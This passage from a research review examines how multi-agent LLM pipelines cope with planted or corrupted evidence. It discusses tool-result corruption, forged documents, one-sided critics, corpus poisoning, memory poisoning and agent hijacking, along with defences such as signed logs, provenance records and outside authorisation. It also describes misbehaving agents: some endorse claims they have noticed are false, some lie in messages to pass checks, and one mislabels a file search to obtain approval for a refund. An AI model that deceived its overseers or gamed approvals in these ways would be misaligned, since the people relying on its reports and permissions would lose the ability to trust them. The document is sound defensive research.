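- A single run answered the question once.
- An independent second run received the same question without the first answer, and its answer became the final one.
- A checking run received the first answer as an untrusted claim, with instructions to check it against the source data. Its answer also became the final one.
- The last method gave both the first run and the checking run a list of general expectations about matters such as units, valid ranges and which name belongs to which value.

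| Method | Correct with corruption | Correct without corruption | Average time with corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 105/118 (89%) | 117/118 | 17 seconds |
| Independent second run | 118/118 (100%) | 117/118 | 36 seconds |
| Checking run | 106/118 (90%) | 109/118 | 34 seconds |
| Checking run with expectations | 115/118 (97%) | 116/118 | 40 seconds |

The independent run solved 13 more corrupted tasks than the single run, a gain of 11 percentage points (95% interval about 6 to 17). The instruction to check the first answer increased the number solved by one. Adding the expectations raised the total to 115, three fewer than an independent run with no special instructions.

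Access to clean data is a likely reason for the large gain. The hidden program altered only the first suitable tool result. If that happened in the first run, the agent received clean results in the second run and could recover by reading the table again, even if it had not been told to check or ignored every warning.

The low score for the checking run is less reliable. Two people rescored a sample of 20 tasks, including some new ones, and found that the automatic scorer had missed correct answers. The checking run's score under corruption rose from 16 correct to 20, the same as the independent run's. The single run stayed at 16 and the version with expectations at 19. The results show a benefit from a second run, but no clear additional benefit from telling an agent to check. They do not show that the instruction is harmful.

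The benefit also depends on the tasks. On another 16 tasks, the single run answered every question correctly despite the corruption, so a second run could not improve the score. Tao and Yin used these tasks to compare allowing one corruption in total across both runs with allowing one in each run. When the second run could also receive a false result, the independent run's score fell from 16 to 15, the checking run's from 14 to 13, and that of the version with expectations from 16 to 13. These differences are too small to show how much of the original 11-point gain came from clean data.

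A more tightly controlled experiment used 24 questions about public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle hire. Every agent started with the same kind of tool call and a general warning that tool outputs might be inaccurate. Haiku answered all 24 questions correctly when the tool result was clean and none correctly when it was fully corrupted.

Tao and Yin then gave it a second attempt with a new tool result, either clean or corrupted. Some runs restarted with only the question, while others received the full record of the failed attempt and an instruction to review it. They ran each question twice in each condition.

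| Second attempt | New result clean | New result corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Restart with only the question | 48/48 correct | 0/48 correct |
| Review the earlier attempt | 47/48 correct | 0/48 correct |

Changing the evidence changed almost every answer, so the gain in this experiment came from the clean evidence. Changing the instruction to review changed almost no answers and made no measurable contribution to the gain. The one failure with clean evidence came from an agent that kept requesting pages of data until it reached its limit. Because the controlled experiment forced the agent to make the relevant tool call, it is unclear what share of the earlier 11-point gain has the same cause.

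The zeros are striking because the agents could have found the correct value. The corruption changed only one calculated value and left the original rows and other calculations intact, so an agent that doubted an average could have divided the total by the count. Despite the warning, none of the 96 runs with a corrupted second result successfully queried the data another way. A false number in an otherwise normal result may arouse less suspicion than a forged notice with the wrong date, which could partly explain why a warning worked so much better for Wang and Mannby.

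When the corruption could recur throughout their work, some agents also made a relevant check and still adopted the false answer. Tao and Yin identified 101 such cases across 1,572 runs in this condition. In 78 of them, every relevant follow-up check had returned corrupted evidence. The other 23 included at least one unaltered result, but the scoring program could find the correct answer among those results in only one case. Most of these agents had therefore not rejected a correct answer that their checks had returned.

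### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table below compares the designs under four threats and gives the number of wrong answers where available. The first three threats come from Wang and Mannby and the last from Tao and Yin's controlled experiment, so counts are comparable only within a column.

The table has the fewest entries in the row closest to an ordinary answer-only verifier, which has to find the answer before stating it. The closest available evidence comes from the checking run on the 118 data tasks and the optional reviewer in *When Tools Lie*, but neither study compared its verifier with one that passed on a source passage instead.

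| Defence | False claim made directly to the deciding model, simulated | Report from a deceived worker, simulated | Forged record read by a sub-agent, real harness | Corrupted tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | Not tested | Not tested | 1/40 | 24/24 |
| Verifier states an answer known to be correct | Protected two of three models | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Verifier must find the answer, then states it | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
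| Deciding agent receives genuine source evidence | 0/180 for each of three models | 0/780 | Not tested | 1/96 |
| Sub-agent must find and quote the source | Not tested | Not tested | 3/40 | Not tested |

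## When the evidence itself is false

Evidence-supplying verifiers got their best results in tests where the evidence was genuine, which nothing guarantees at the payment firm. A verifier that searches the folder for passages about the fee may find the planted notice, quote it and label the $7,200 claim "supported". The label is accurate, because the notice does give that fee. The analyst now has a quotation as well as the reader's report and may be less likely to doubt either, even though a second copy of the same page adds no evidence, as the earlier odds calculation showed.

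### Support, authenticity and independence

How much a passage should count for depends on three properties, and a check for one of them does not test the others.

| Property | Question | How it can fail at the payment firm |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Does the passage establish the claim? | The quoted clause gives the fee for a different job |
| Authenticity | Does it come from the stated source, unaltered and current? | Someone planted the notice, or a newer contract has replaced the quoted one |
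| Independence | Could whatever made the claim wrong have made this passage wrong too? | The reader and the verifier both relied on the notice |

Suppose a colleague reads the notice and mentions the $7,200 fee in an email. The email is authentic and supports the claim, but it is not independent of the notice, so if the notice is forged, the email is wrong as well.

A source can be independent of one cause of error but not another. Someone who can write only to the firm's folder cannot alter the supplier's own copy of the contract, so that copy is independent of tampering in the folder, but not of a typing error that both parties overlooked when they signed. Even a passage with all three properties can therefore be false, though in fewer ways.

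### Rereading the same copy

Rajpurohit and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on 60 questions about company filings to find out why their validator had passed AMD's figures as NVIDIA's. Each answer was a figure that appeared verbatim in a known passage. Alongside each original passage, they used a copy in which they had multiplied the key figure by 0.73, 0.82, 1.18 or 1.27. A factor of 1.18 would turn a fee of $4,200 into $4,956. They left the rest of the copy unchanged, so nothing in it looked out of place.

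Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, answered from either the original evidence or a corrupted version. A "shared" check passed the answer if its figure appeared in the version the model had read, which is roughly what the FinVeriQA validator does. An "independent" check passed it only if the figure appeared in the original. The researchers repeated the corrupted condition on 40 questions with DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model that reasons before answering. Brackets give 95% intervals.

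| Check | Silent errors, clean evidence (Mistral) | Silent errors, corrupted evidence (Mistral) | Answers flagged, corrupted evidence (Mistral) | Answers flagged, corrupted evidence (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Shared | 0.50 | 0.65 | 35% (23–47%) | 68% (53–80%) |
| Independent | 0.50 | 0.23 | 77% (65–87%) | 90% (80–97%) |

With corrupted evidence, all of Mistral's answers were wrong. The independent check caught 25 that the shared check missed, and missed none that the shared check caught. If the two checks were equally good, a split that uneven would occur by chance about six times in 100 million.

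Of the 60 wrong answers, 21 gave a figure that was not in the corrupted passage, so Mistral had made a further mistake of its own. The shared check flagged these 21 and no others. Another 25 gave a figure that was in the corrupted passage but not in the original. This must be the altered figure, because the two versions differ nowhere else, and the shared check passed all 25 answers. Its 35% detection rate therefore comes entirely from catching Mistral's own mistakes, not from detecting the corruption.

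The same reasoning explains DeepSeek's higher rate. The shared check flagged about 27 of its 40 answers because their figures did not match the passage, and the independent check flagged nine more. DeepSeek was no less affected by the false figure, since its majority answer was right 35% of the time with clean evidence and 3% with corrupted evidence.

The remaining 14 of Mistral's wrong answers passed both checks because their figures do occur in the genuine passage, perhaps in another row of a table. Having the original document helps little when a check tests only whether a number appears somewhere in it. This weakness probably also explains the odd result that the independent check left more silent errors with clean evidence (0.50) than with corrupted evidence (0.23). Comparison with the original easily catches an altered figure, but not a real figure that answers a different question.

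Asking the model the same question several times did not protect against corrupted evidence. Mistral answered each question five times, and the average agreement among its answers was 0.55 with clean evidence and 0.59 with corrupted evidence, while the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to zero. The answers agreed because they all relied on the same corrupted evidence. When Rajpurohit and colleagues instead swapped in a different, easily confused passage, the model mostly declined to answer, and this did far less harm than a plausible wrong value in the right passage.

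The researchers gave the independent check the uncorrupted passage, an advantage no deployed system has, so its 77% is an upper limit on what such a check could catch. A deployed check would have to fetch the filing again from the regulator. The payment firm could ask the supplier for its copy of the contract, or keep signed contracts in an archive that the agents and their tools cannot write to.

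### Checking the source and the date

Even when no second copy is available, ordinary code can test whether evidence is authentic if something trustworthy has recorded where each piece came from. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a system that does this for agents that configure computer networks.

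Each agent controls one router, and a change works only if the other routers respond as intended, so an agent's log of accepted commands does not show that the change worked. Of 45 recorded attempts, 32 left the network in the intended state, but a judge given only the commands and their immediate results approved none of them. EvidenceNet collected new observations from the routers and agreed with a separate evaluator in all 45 cases.

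A fixed list specifies every observation that the job requires: which router must supply it, the exact query, and the result that counts as success. Trusted software runs the queries and stores each output with its source, the command and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It also stores an epoch, a counter that rises after every successful configuration change. EvidenceNet accepts the job as complete only if every observation on the list passes four tests:

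- The record matches the requested router, command and hash.
- Its epoch is the current one, so nothing has changed since the observation.
- The output meets the stated condition for success.
- A language model that reads the collected evidence agrees that it supports the conclusion.

The model can veto the job but cannot overrule a failed test. The first two tests cover authenticity, and the other two cover support.

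Zhang and colleagues then tampered with the evidence. They took one successful run from each of three tasks and replayed it three times under each of five conditions. The table gives the number of cases that each method accepted.

| Evidence | Was the network working? | Judge that saw only the content | Code tests alone | Code tests and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | 9/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
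| From the wrong router | Yes | 9/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 |
| Another record substituted | Yes | 9/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 |
| Out of date, from before a fault | No | 9/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 |
| Current, from after the fault | No | 0/9 | 0/9 | 0/9 |

The content-only judge rejected every current observation of a faulty network, so it could read the evidence well enough. But it accepted all 27 sets of evidence with the wrong source, a substituted record or an old date, because their content was satisfactory. The code tests rejected all 27, and adding the model to these tests changed no decisions.

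In 18 of those 27 cases, however, the network was working, so the content-only judge's conclusion was true even though the evidence could not establish it. In the other nine, the evidence was out of date and the conclusion was false. The strict tests would have made the operator collect new evidence in the 18 cases as well, which is reasonable for a network change but may be too much work for a trivial claim. The 27 cases also come from only three underlying runs.

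A second test gave the model a better chance to contribute. Zhang and colleagues planted defects that were visible in the text but that the code did not yet test for, such as an observation that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw device output. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each judged all 24 altered sets three times and accepted them every time. A short set of rules caught all 24, but the researchers had written the rules specifically for these four kinds of defect. Stronger models might do better, and a model might notice unfamiliar defects that no rule covers, but EvidenceNet provides no evidence of that benefit so far.

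The defence depends on honest sources. The researchers substituted real records and never had a router send a false report. A compromised router could send one that passes the tests for source, date and content, and a valid signature would show only who issued it. At the payment firm, code of this kind would reject the planted notice if the firm kept a register of genuine documents, but it would still accept a real contract in which the supplier had deliberately stated the wrong fee.

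### Crediting a claim to the right source

An answer can also credit a claim to the wrong source when another source in the evidence supports it. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. An assistant with access to a patient's chart and to research papers writes that, according to the chart, the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths. That finding comes from a clinical trial and does not appear in the chart, which lists the patient's diagnoses and medicines.

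A verifier that pools all the evidence finds the trial and marks the claim as supported. A doctor who reads the answer may then believe that the record describes this patient's own response to the drug. ProvenanceGuard avoids the error by checking support and attribution separately, in three steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims and finds the source whose text is closest in meaning to each one.
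2. It tests whether that source supports the claim, using a model trained to classify one text as implying, contradicting or leaving open another, together with checks on exact values such as doses and dates.
3. It compares the supporting source with the one that the answer names or implies, and blocks the answer if they do not match.

The same separation matters at the payment firm. A pooled check would accept the memo sentence "under the signed contract, the fee is $7,200" because the figure appears in the notice. A source-aware check would block it because the figure is not in the contract. But both checks would accept "according to the correction notice, the fee is $7,200". Correct attribution makes a forged source easier to question, but it does not make the source true, as Alvarez and colleagues acknowledge.

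On 361 claims from real runs of a medical assistant, ProvenanceGuard was about as good at deciding which claims to block as MiniCheck, the best pooled method. Their F1 scores were 0.80 and 0.78, a difference that chance could easily explain. About a third of the claims ProvenanceGuard blocked were supported. It chose the right source for 86% of the claims that had one, but it never had more than two candidates to choose from.

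In a harder test with many similar sources, such as the charts of different patients, the share of claims for which it found the right source fell to 50%. It both found the right source and classified the relation correctly for only 23% of claims. That figure was 13% when the distractor was the wrong patient's chart or a similar record. A folder with a contract, two drafts and a correction notice would pose the same difficulty.

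ProvenanceGuard caught all 50 errors that Alvarez and colleagues created by swapping the chart and the literature. Each answer contained one obvious swap, so this was a basic test of the mechanism. The ordinary runs contained no clear opportunities for this kind of confusion, and nobody yet knows how often it happens in practice.

### A direct falsehood and scattered facts

Often no single passage is enough to confirm or refute a claim. Suppose the payment firm's contract sets a rate of $70 an hour and a separate timesheet records 60 hours. The fee is still $4,200, but neither document contains that number. A verifier that searches for passages about the fee will probably first find the planted notice, which does contain a number.

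*DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents on false evidence. Each of its 100 tasks has one right answer, which an agent can work out from either of two sets of records. One task asks which supplier both held a current safety certificate and made all three of its March deliveries on time. To answer it, an agent must compare certificates with delivery logs. In the "noisy" condition, the researchers keep all the genuine records and add one ordinary-looking document that names the wrong supplier.

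| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Previously correct answers that changed to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |

The damage also occurred in a different research system, where GPT-5.4's score fell from 70% to 22%. GPT-5.4 did equally badly whether the false document looked like a trade review or an official audit report. Presenting the document as a hedged forum post raised the score from 12 to 35 out of 100, so apparent credibility mattered, but most answers were still wrong.

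In all 100 noisy runs, GPT-5.4 retrieved the false document and at least one genuine record that bore on the answer. But it made an average of 4.5 searches, compared with 7.1 without the false document, and found a complete set of records in 16 runs, compared with 45. In one of three runs that were read closely, the agent stopped too early. In the other two, it gave the false answer even though it had already retrieved text that refuted it.

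A simple model in *DRNOISE* shows how much damage early stopping can do by itself. Suppose that an agent has read the false document and needs *m* more searches to refute it, and that before each search it stops with probability *s*. If it always answers correctly once it has the refutation, its chance of giving the false answer is

1 − (1 − s)^m.

With *s* at 0.3 and *m* at 3, the chance is 66%. A larger search budget does not help, because the agent stops searching before it uses up its budget. The benchmark includes no estimates of *s* or *m* for real models, so the formula illustrates the mechanism but does not predict any of the scores.

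Several changes reduced the harm to GPT-5.4. These tests used a single run with a baseline of 12 correct answers.

| Change, with the false document present | Correct answers, of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify the evidence | 28 |
| Instructions to check summaries against underlying records | 64–67 |
| One set of records replaced by a true report that states the answer | 63 |
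| All the genuine records placed in front of the model | 91 |

The general instruction helped a little. The more specific instructions helped much more, but whoever wrote them knew the attack would be a summary, so they are not a fair test of a general defence.

The last row is the most encouraging result for verifiers that supply evidence. GPT-5.4 could usually reject the false document when it was given every relevant record and did not have to search. But the people who supplied those records already knew which ones mattered. A verifier would have to find them itself, and could make the same mistake of stopping at the first document that states an answer. To avoid that, it would need to treat a summary as another claim to check and look for the records behind it.

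### Genuine pages that support a wrong answer

An unreliable verifier can mislead without forging evidence by citing a real page that appears to support the wrong answer. *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called WAFER-QA to measure this effect. One model answers a question, a second model criticises the answer, and the first may then revise it. The default instructions tell the first model to assess the criticism and change its answer only if it has good reason.

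Ming and colleagues first tested criticism without real evidence on a set of science questions that are easy for strong models. In this test, the critic objected to every answer, right or wrong.

| Criticism | GPT-4o accuracy | o4-mini accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 97.6% |
| A bare statement that the answer looks wrong | 76.0% | about 93% |
| Invented studies and statistics | 54.6% | 95.4% |

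For WAFER-QA, a model with web access searched for pages that supported an answer other than the accepted one. The researchers kept only the 1,282 questions for which three separate searches all found plausible evidence. The critic then quoted this evidence with its source. After one round of criticism, most of the stronger models lost more than 50% of their accuracy, and o4-mini was the exception.

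The quotations came from real pages. The main problem was that the critic had searched for evidence on only one side. On the open web, such a search can succeed for many false claims, so finding support is weak evidence that a claim is true. An honest pipeline runs the same risk if its verifier is told to find support for the reader's claim. The verifier should search just as hard for passages that contradict the claim.

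Some of the lost accuracy may not be real errors. For 708 of the questions, the model had no passage to rely on, and the web evidence may support more than one answer. Models gave several answers or pointed out an ambiguity in only 8–27% of cases, even when Ming and colleagues told them they could. The other 574 questions came with a passage that determined the right answer, and accuracy fell sharply on those too.

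All the models date from April 2025 or earlier, so the measured size of the effect is out of date. The reasoning models were already much harder to mislead with invented evidence, and o4-mini, unlike GPT-4o, rarely switched back and forth over repeated rounds. But the false expert notes described earlier overturned correct verdicts by much newer models, so the weakness has not disappeared.

### Keeping the text away from the writer

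If persuasive text can mislead the deciding agent, a developer can stop that agent from reading it, which is the opposite of attaching the source passage. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which the agent that writes the final answer never sees a retrieved document. An extractor reduces the documents to short factual claims. An auditor compares the claims, a gate decides whether enough remain to answer the question, and the writer uses only those that pass.

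The design addresses attacks that warnings fail to stop. When Yu and colleagues told a model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious documents, the attack success rate fell from 34% to 24%. In some of the attacks that still succeeded, the model noticed the contradiction while reasoning but endorsed the false claim anyway.

The auditor gives each claim a risk score,

R = I × (1 − S),

and rejects the claim if R exceeds 0.65. I is the claim's influence, a measure of how much the answer changes without it. S is its support, the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. A claim that changes the answer a great deal and appears in only one document is therefore suspicious.

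The payment firm shows where this rule works and where it fails. In this illustration, every claim has an influence of 0.9.

| Documents about the fee | Claim | Support | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contract and one forgery | $4,200 | 0 | 0.90 | Reject |
| The contract and one forgery | $7,200 | 0 | 0.90 | Reject |
| The contract and three forgeries | $4,200 | 0 | 0.90 | Reject |
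| The contract and three forgeries | $7,200 | 2/3 | 0.30 | Accept |

With one forgery, the system rejects both fees and declines to answer, which is safe but unhelpful. With three matching forgeries, it rejects the contract and accepts the false fee. Removing one of several copies would also change the answer less, so the repeated claim's real risk score would probably be even lower.

On average across five sets of questions, ordinary attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Cordon-MAS, 14.3% against the best of the other defences, and 27.5% against an undefended system. The rates could vary widely between samples. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the rate for Cordon-MAS was 2.0% in one sample and 26.5% in another.

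When the planted documents corroborated each other, their claims got past the auditor 70.3% of the time, and 63.3% of the attacks got through the whole system. In a separate test, five agreeing documents presented the false claim as a correction of earlier research. On SciFact, 26% of those attacks succeeded, compared with 62% against the undefended system. This partial protection depended on an added check of whether the claim was plausible given the model's general knowledge, and that check would not help with a false claim about a supplier's fee.

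Cordon-MAS also refuses many questions that it could have answered. Without any attack, it answered about 60% of all questions and only 40% of those that required facts from several documents. The undefended system answered every question but was often wrong, so it got only slightly more right overall, about 53% compared with 49% for Cordon-MAS. A firm that can send the refused questions to a person may prefer Cordon-MAS.

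Short claims have another drawback for a pipeline that relies on details to catch forgeries. A claim such as "the fee is $7,200, from the correction notice" removes any persuasive language or hidden instruction, but it also hides the early date and the missing reference number. A sub-agent's report can hide these details too.

Once an attacker controls most of the documents on a subject, an auditor cannot tell a planted consensus from a real one by comparing the documents. Yu and colleagues conclude that the auditor then needs information from outside the collection, such as a trusted record of where each document came from.

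## Keeping origin and permission attached to a message

A trusted record of a document's origin helps the analyst only if it arrives with the claim. A plain sentence such as "the fee is $4,200" doesn't include the origin, so the reader could instead send a structured record containing both.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The fee is $4,200 |
| Support status | Supported |
| Source | Signed contract, clause 4 |
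| Quoted evidence | "The fee for the work is $4,200." |
| Transmission history | Reader to analyst, analyst to writer |

If the writer condenses this to "the fee is $4,200", only the first field survives, and a reader can't tell whether the fee is correct or invented. The support status is easy to lose because the sentence reads just as well without it. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that ordinary summaries and stored notes often drop an "unverified" label, and that models checking a risky action are then more likely to approve it. The source, quotation and history are probably also at risk when an agent has to be brief, since they take up most of the record.

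### How well a record survives five agents

Cao and Dou tested records with these five fields on claims from FEVER, a collection of statements that people had compared with Wikipedia. They kept only the claims for which Wikipedia had too little evidence to support or refute them. Each of the five agents in a chain either summarised the previous agent's text or received the full record and had to return a record in a fixed format.

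Cao and Dou repeated the chains that used the same model at all five stages, this time with five open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Another chain used all five in a fixed order: Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite. Every claim went through each chain three times. The paper does not give the number of claims, but its percentages fit a set of 500.

A classifier checked whether each output implied the original claim and whether the claim implied the output. If both were true, the output counted as equivalent. If only the output implied the claim, it had added something and counted as expanded. Other categories covered lost content, contradictions and drift to a different claim.

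Two further measures had a minimum of 0. Unsupported detail is the share of statements in an output that neither the original claim nor the available evidence supports. Semantic drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning.

The table gives the results after the fifth agent.

| Measure | Same model, text only | Same model, record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, record |
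|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Expanded | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Unsupported detail | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |
| Semantic drift | 0.104 | 0.006 | 0.194 | 0.007 |

The improvement is large, but the record changed the task as well as the information. An agent writing a summary tends to rephrase the claim, while one filling in a claim field may copy it. Cao and Dou did not test the fields separately, so the format alone might account for much of the benefit. The payment firm would benefit from accurate copying whatever the cause.

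The records survived less well than the claims. An output counted as complete only if its format was valid and its status, source, evidence and history all matched what the agent had received, so the score does not show which field was lost. In the mixed chain, Mistral returned a complete record in 64.6% of cases, even though it kept the meaning of the claim in 95.8%. Granite, the next agent, scored 99.9%, but it was scored only against the information it received, so this does not show that it restored anything Mistral had lost.

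Across the same-model chains, 84.3% to 93.6% of runs returned a complete record at each stage, so at most 84.3% could have done so at every stage. If losses at different stages were independent, the figure would be about 60%. A developer can avoid most of this loss by having ordinary code store the record and attach it to each message, so that no model has to copy it.

A well-preserved record can still contain a false claim. Cao and Dou's system does not block claims, and no agent in the experiment had to make a decision based on a record. If the reader sends the analyst the figure $7,200 with the status "not verified", the label protects the firm only if the analyst takes the label into account.

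### What a signature adds

Any agent that fills in a record can get it wrong. A reader that treats the planted notice as genuine may mark $7,200 as "supported", and an attacker who can alter messages may change the fee before it reaches the analyst.

A digital signature lets the recipient detect an altered message. The sender uses a private key to compute a short code from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this text.

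A signature does not show that the text is true or that the sender had permission to do what the message describes or requests. If the notice fools the reader, the reader signs a report of $7,200 and the signature is still valid. The analyst needs evidence to confirm the text and someone with authority to confirm the permission.

### Messages that carry proof

Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes "proof-carrying messages", which add both evidence and permission to the signature. The evidence comes from a log that the sending agent cannot write to. The protocol works in five steps:

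1. The agent submits each tool call to a separate service called the signer. The signer holds the keys, applies the firm's policy, and asks a person for approval where the policy requires it.
2. The signer adds each event to a permanent log and marks who reported the result. If a trusted gateway ran the tool, the result can prove a claim. If the agent ran the tool itself, the result counts only as the agent's word.
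3. The agent drafts a message and attaches the log records behind each claim. The signer adds the time and a single-use number, then signs the message in that agent's name and no other.
4. The receiver checks the signature and the records, and labels each claim "proven", "unproven" or "failed".
5. The receiver rejects the message if any claim fails. If some claims are merely unproven, it may accept the message but should treat those claims as the sender's word.

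The log is a Merkle tree, a structure that makes later changes easy to detect. The signer hashes every record, repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole log, and signs that hash. Showing that a record belongs to a log of *n* records takes about log₂ *n* other hashes, or 20 for a million records.

Permission is a grant that must begin with a named person's approval. At the payment firm, a manager might approve payments of up to $5,000 to the supplier for one hour. If the grant allows delegation, the analyst can pass it on with a limit of $4,500 but not $6,000. A request to pay $7,200 would fail, however convincing the notice was, but a false fee of $4,900 would still be allowed under the manager's original grant.

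An approval also has to refer to the right action. Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so a dishonest agent could name a harmless file search "refund approved", get a person to approve the search, and then cite that approval as permission for a refund. An early draft of PCM accepted this. The current version requires three linked records: the approval, the request that the person answered, and the tool call behind that request. It also compares the approved terms with the message.

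Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real software runs, 712 of which contained a lie of one of 16 kinds.

| Outcome for the 712 lies | Number |
|---|---|
| Rejected | 626 |
| Accepted only as unproven | 76 |
| Accepted as true | 10 |

A receiver using plain Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for communication between agents, accepted all 712. Models of six deployed protocols accepted between 504 and 712, and a combination of three of them accepted just over half. PCM also labelled as unproven all 72 claims that relied on the agent's own report. Checking a message took about a millisecond.

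The 10 lies that got through all used out-of-date evidence. In these cases, a set of software tests had passed and then failed after someone changed the code, but the sender cited the earlier pass. The log record of that pass was genuine, and PCM proves only that an event happened, so the receiver has to decide whether the evidence is recent enough. EvidenceNet, the network system described earlier, catches this kind of error with a counter that rises after every change.

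Ghosh wrote both the protocol and the lies used to test it, and changed some rules after the benchmark exposed faults. One fault involved the address 0127.0.0.1, which some programs read as 127.0.0.1 and others as 87.0.0.1. A sender could use the difference to give false proof that it had contacted a computer it never reached. PCM now treats such addresses as unproven. Other attackers might find gaps that Ghosh missed, so the acceptance rate of 1.4% may be optimistic. The signer is also a single point of failure, because anyone who obtains its key can forge messages, grants and log records.

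PCM covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved a call, that an agent reached a particular host, and that it wrote a particular file. A message could prove that the manager approved the payment, but not that the contract sets the fee at $4,200, so the analyst would still need the fee clause.

### Proving a fact about a hidden number

If the contract is confidential, the reader may be unable to send the clause. A zero-knowledge proof lets one agent convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system that uses such proofs to show that a value is within a limit. In the main example, a trading agent proves that a client's $7.35 million order is within a $10 million cap without revealing the order's value.

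The same method could show that a fee is within the payment firm's budget. The reader first commits to the fee *v* by sending

C = vG + rH.

Here G and H are public elements of a mathematical group, and *r* is a random number that hides the fee. The reader cannot later claim to have committed to a different fee. The budget *b* is public, so the analyst can calculate bG − C, which is a commitment to b − v. The reader then proves that both *v* and b − v lie between 0 and a fixed upper limit.

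With a fee of $4,200 and a budget of $5,000, the hidden numbers are the fee, 4,200, and the difference, 800, and the proof succeeds. With a fee of $7,200, the difference is −2,200. The group's arithmetic wraps around, so this negative number becomes a very large positive one outside the permitted range, and the reader cannot produce a valid proof. For numbers of up to 32 bits, a proof took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check.

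Gopalakrishna calls this weakness the "source-integrity gap". The proof covers the number the agent committed to, but does not connect that number to the contract. If the planted notice gives a fee of $4,900, the reader can commit to that number and honestly prove that it is within the budget. The analyst receives the verdict without its source, and cannot even check the notice for an early date, because the method is designed to keep the document hidden.

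Gopalakrishna proposes running the proving program in an enclave, a protected area of a computer that can certify which program is running inside it. The certificate contains a hash of the commitment, and the proof depends on a hash of the certificate, so an attacker cannot combine a valid certificate with a proof from another program.

The tests so far have used a simulated certificate authority whose secret anyone can derive, so they show that the software works but provide no evidence that it is secure. Real hardware would certify only the program, which could still receive false data. To prevent that, the program would need its own encrypted connection to the system that holds the contract, and even then the contract stored there might be a forgery.

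### Permission from outside the pipeline

The firm can limit the damage from a false claim even when no agent detects it. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a pipeline that could change a database of 1,000 email records. A supervisor made of ordinary code passed each task to a researcher, which gathered information, then to a validator, which approved or rejected the task, and then to an executor, which carried out approved actions. The pipeline ran each of 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks three times per condition. The researcher and validator used a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters.

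In the first attack, memory poisoning, the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that always forged an approval. In the second, agent hijacking, the validator was genuine, but the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a false statement that the task was already approved.

As a defence, the executor required authorisation from outside the agents' discussion. It needed a signed, single-use token for the task and checked the action against a separate policy.

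| Attack | Outside authorisation | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked | Unsafe tasks where the validator failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Agent hijacking | Off | 0% | 59.3% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | On | 0% | 49.1% | 0% |

Under memory poisoning, outside authorisation reduced unsafe actions from 100% to 0%, even though the validator remained compromised throughout. The experiment shows what happens after a reviewer has failed completely. Because it replaced the validator with a substitute that never consulted a model, the validator's failure rate does not measure how easily attackers can fool models.

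Safin and colleagues tested the two parts of the defence separately against an attacker who also held the signing key. The signed token alone gave the same result as no defence, since the attacker could sign a forged approval. The policy alone blocked as much as the token and policy together. The researchers ran the 60 tasks only once per condition. A token might still help against an attacker who lacks the key or one who tries to reuse an old approval, but the researchers did not test those cases.

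The policy worked because it evaluated only the proposed action and the data that the action would affect. It did not take the agents' messages or the retrieved documents as input, so an attacker could not influence it by planting text there.

However, a policy's protection depends on its rules. The first version copied the labels that the researchers used to score the tasks, so its perfect result shows only that the executor followed the policy. A second version listed permitted actions without using those labels and also let no unsafe action through. But it agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks, and Safin and colleagues acknowledge that the same group wrote both policies. Rules written by someone else, or applied to unfamiliar tasks, may leave gaps.

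At the payment firm, a policy could forbid payments to unknown accounts and payments above $5,000. Like the manager's grant, it would stop a payment of $7,200 but not one of $4,900, so the firm would still need to check the fee itself.

Agent hijacking instead caused wrongful rejections. The genuine validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, even without outside authorisation, but the false approval also led it to reject legitimate ones. With authorisation on, it blocked 49.1% of safe tasks. The 95% interval is wide, from 28% to 70%, and overlaps the one for runs without authorisation. Outside authorisation cannot reduce these rejections because it can only block actions the validator has approved.

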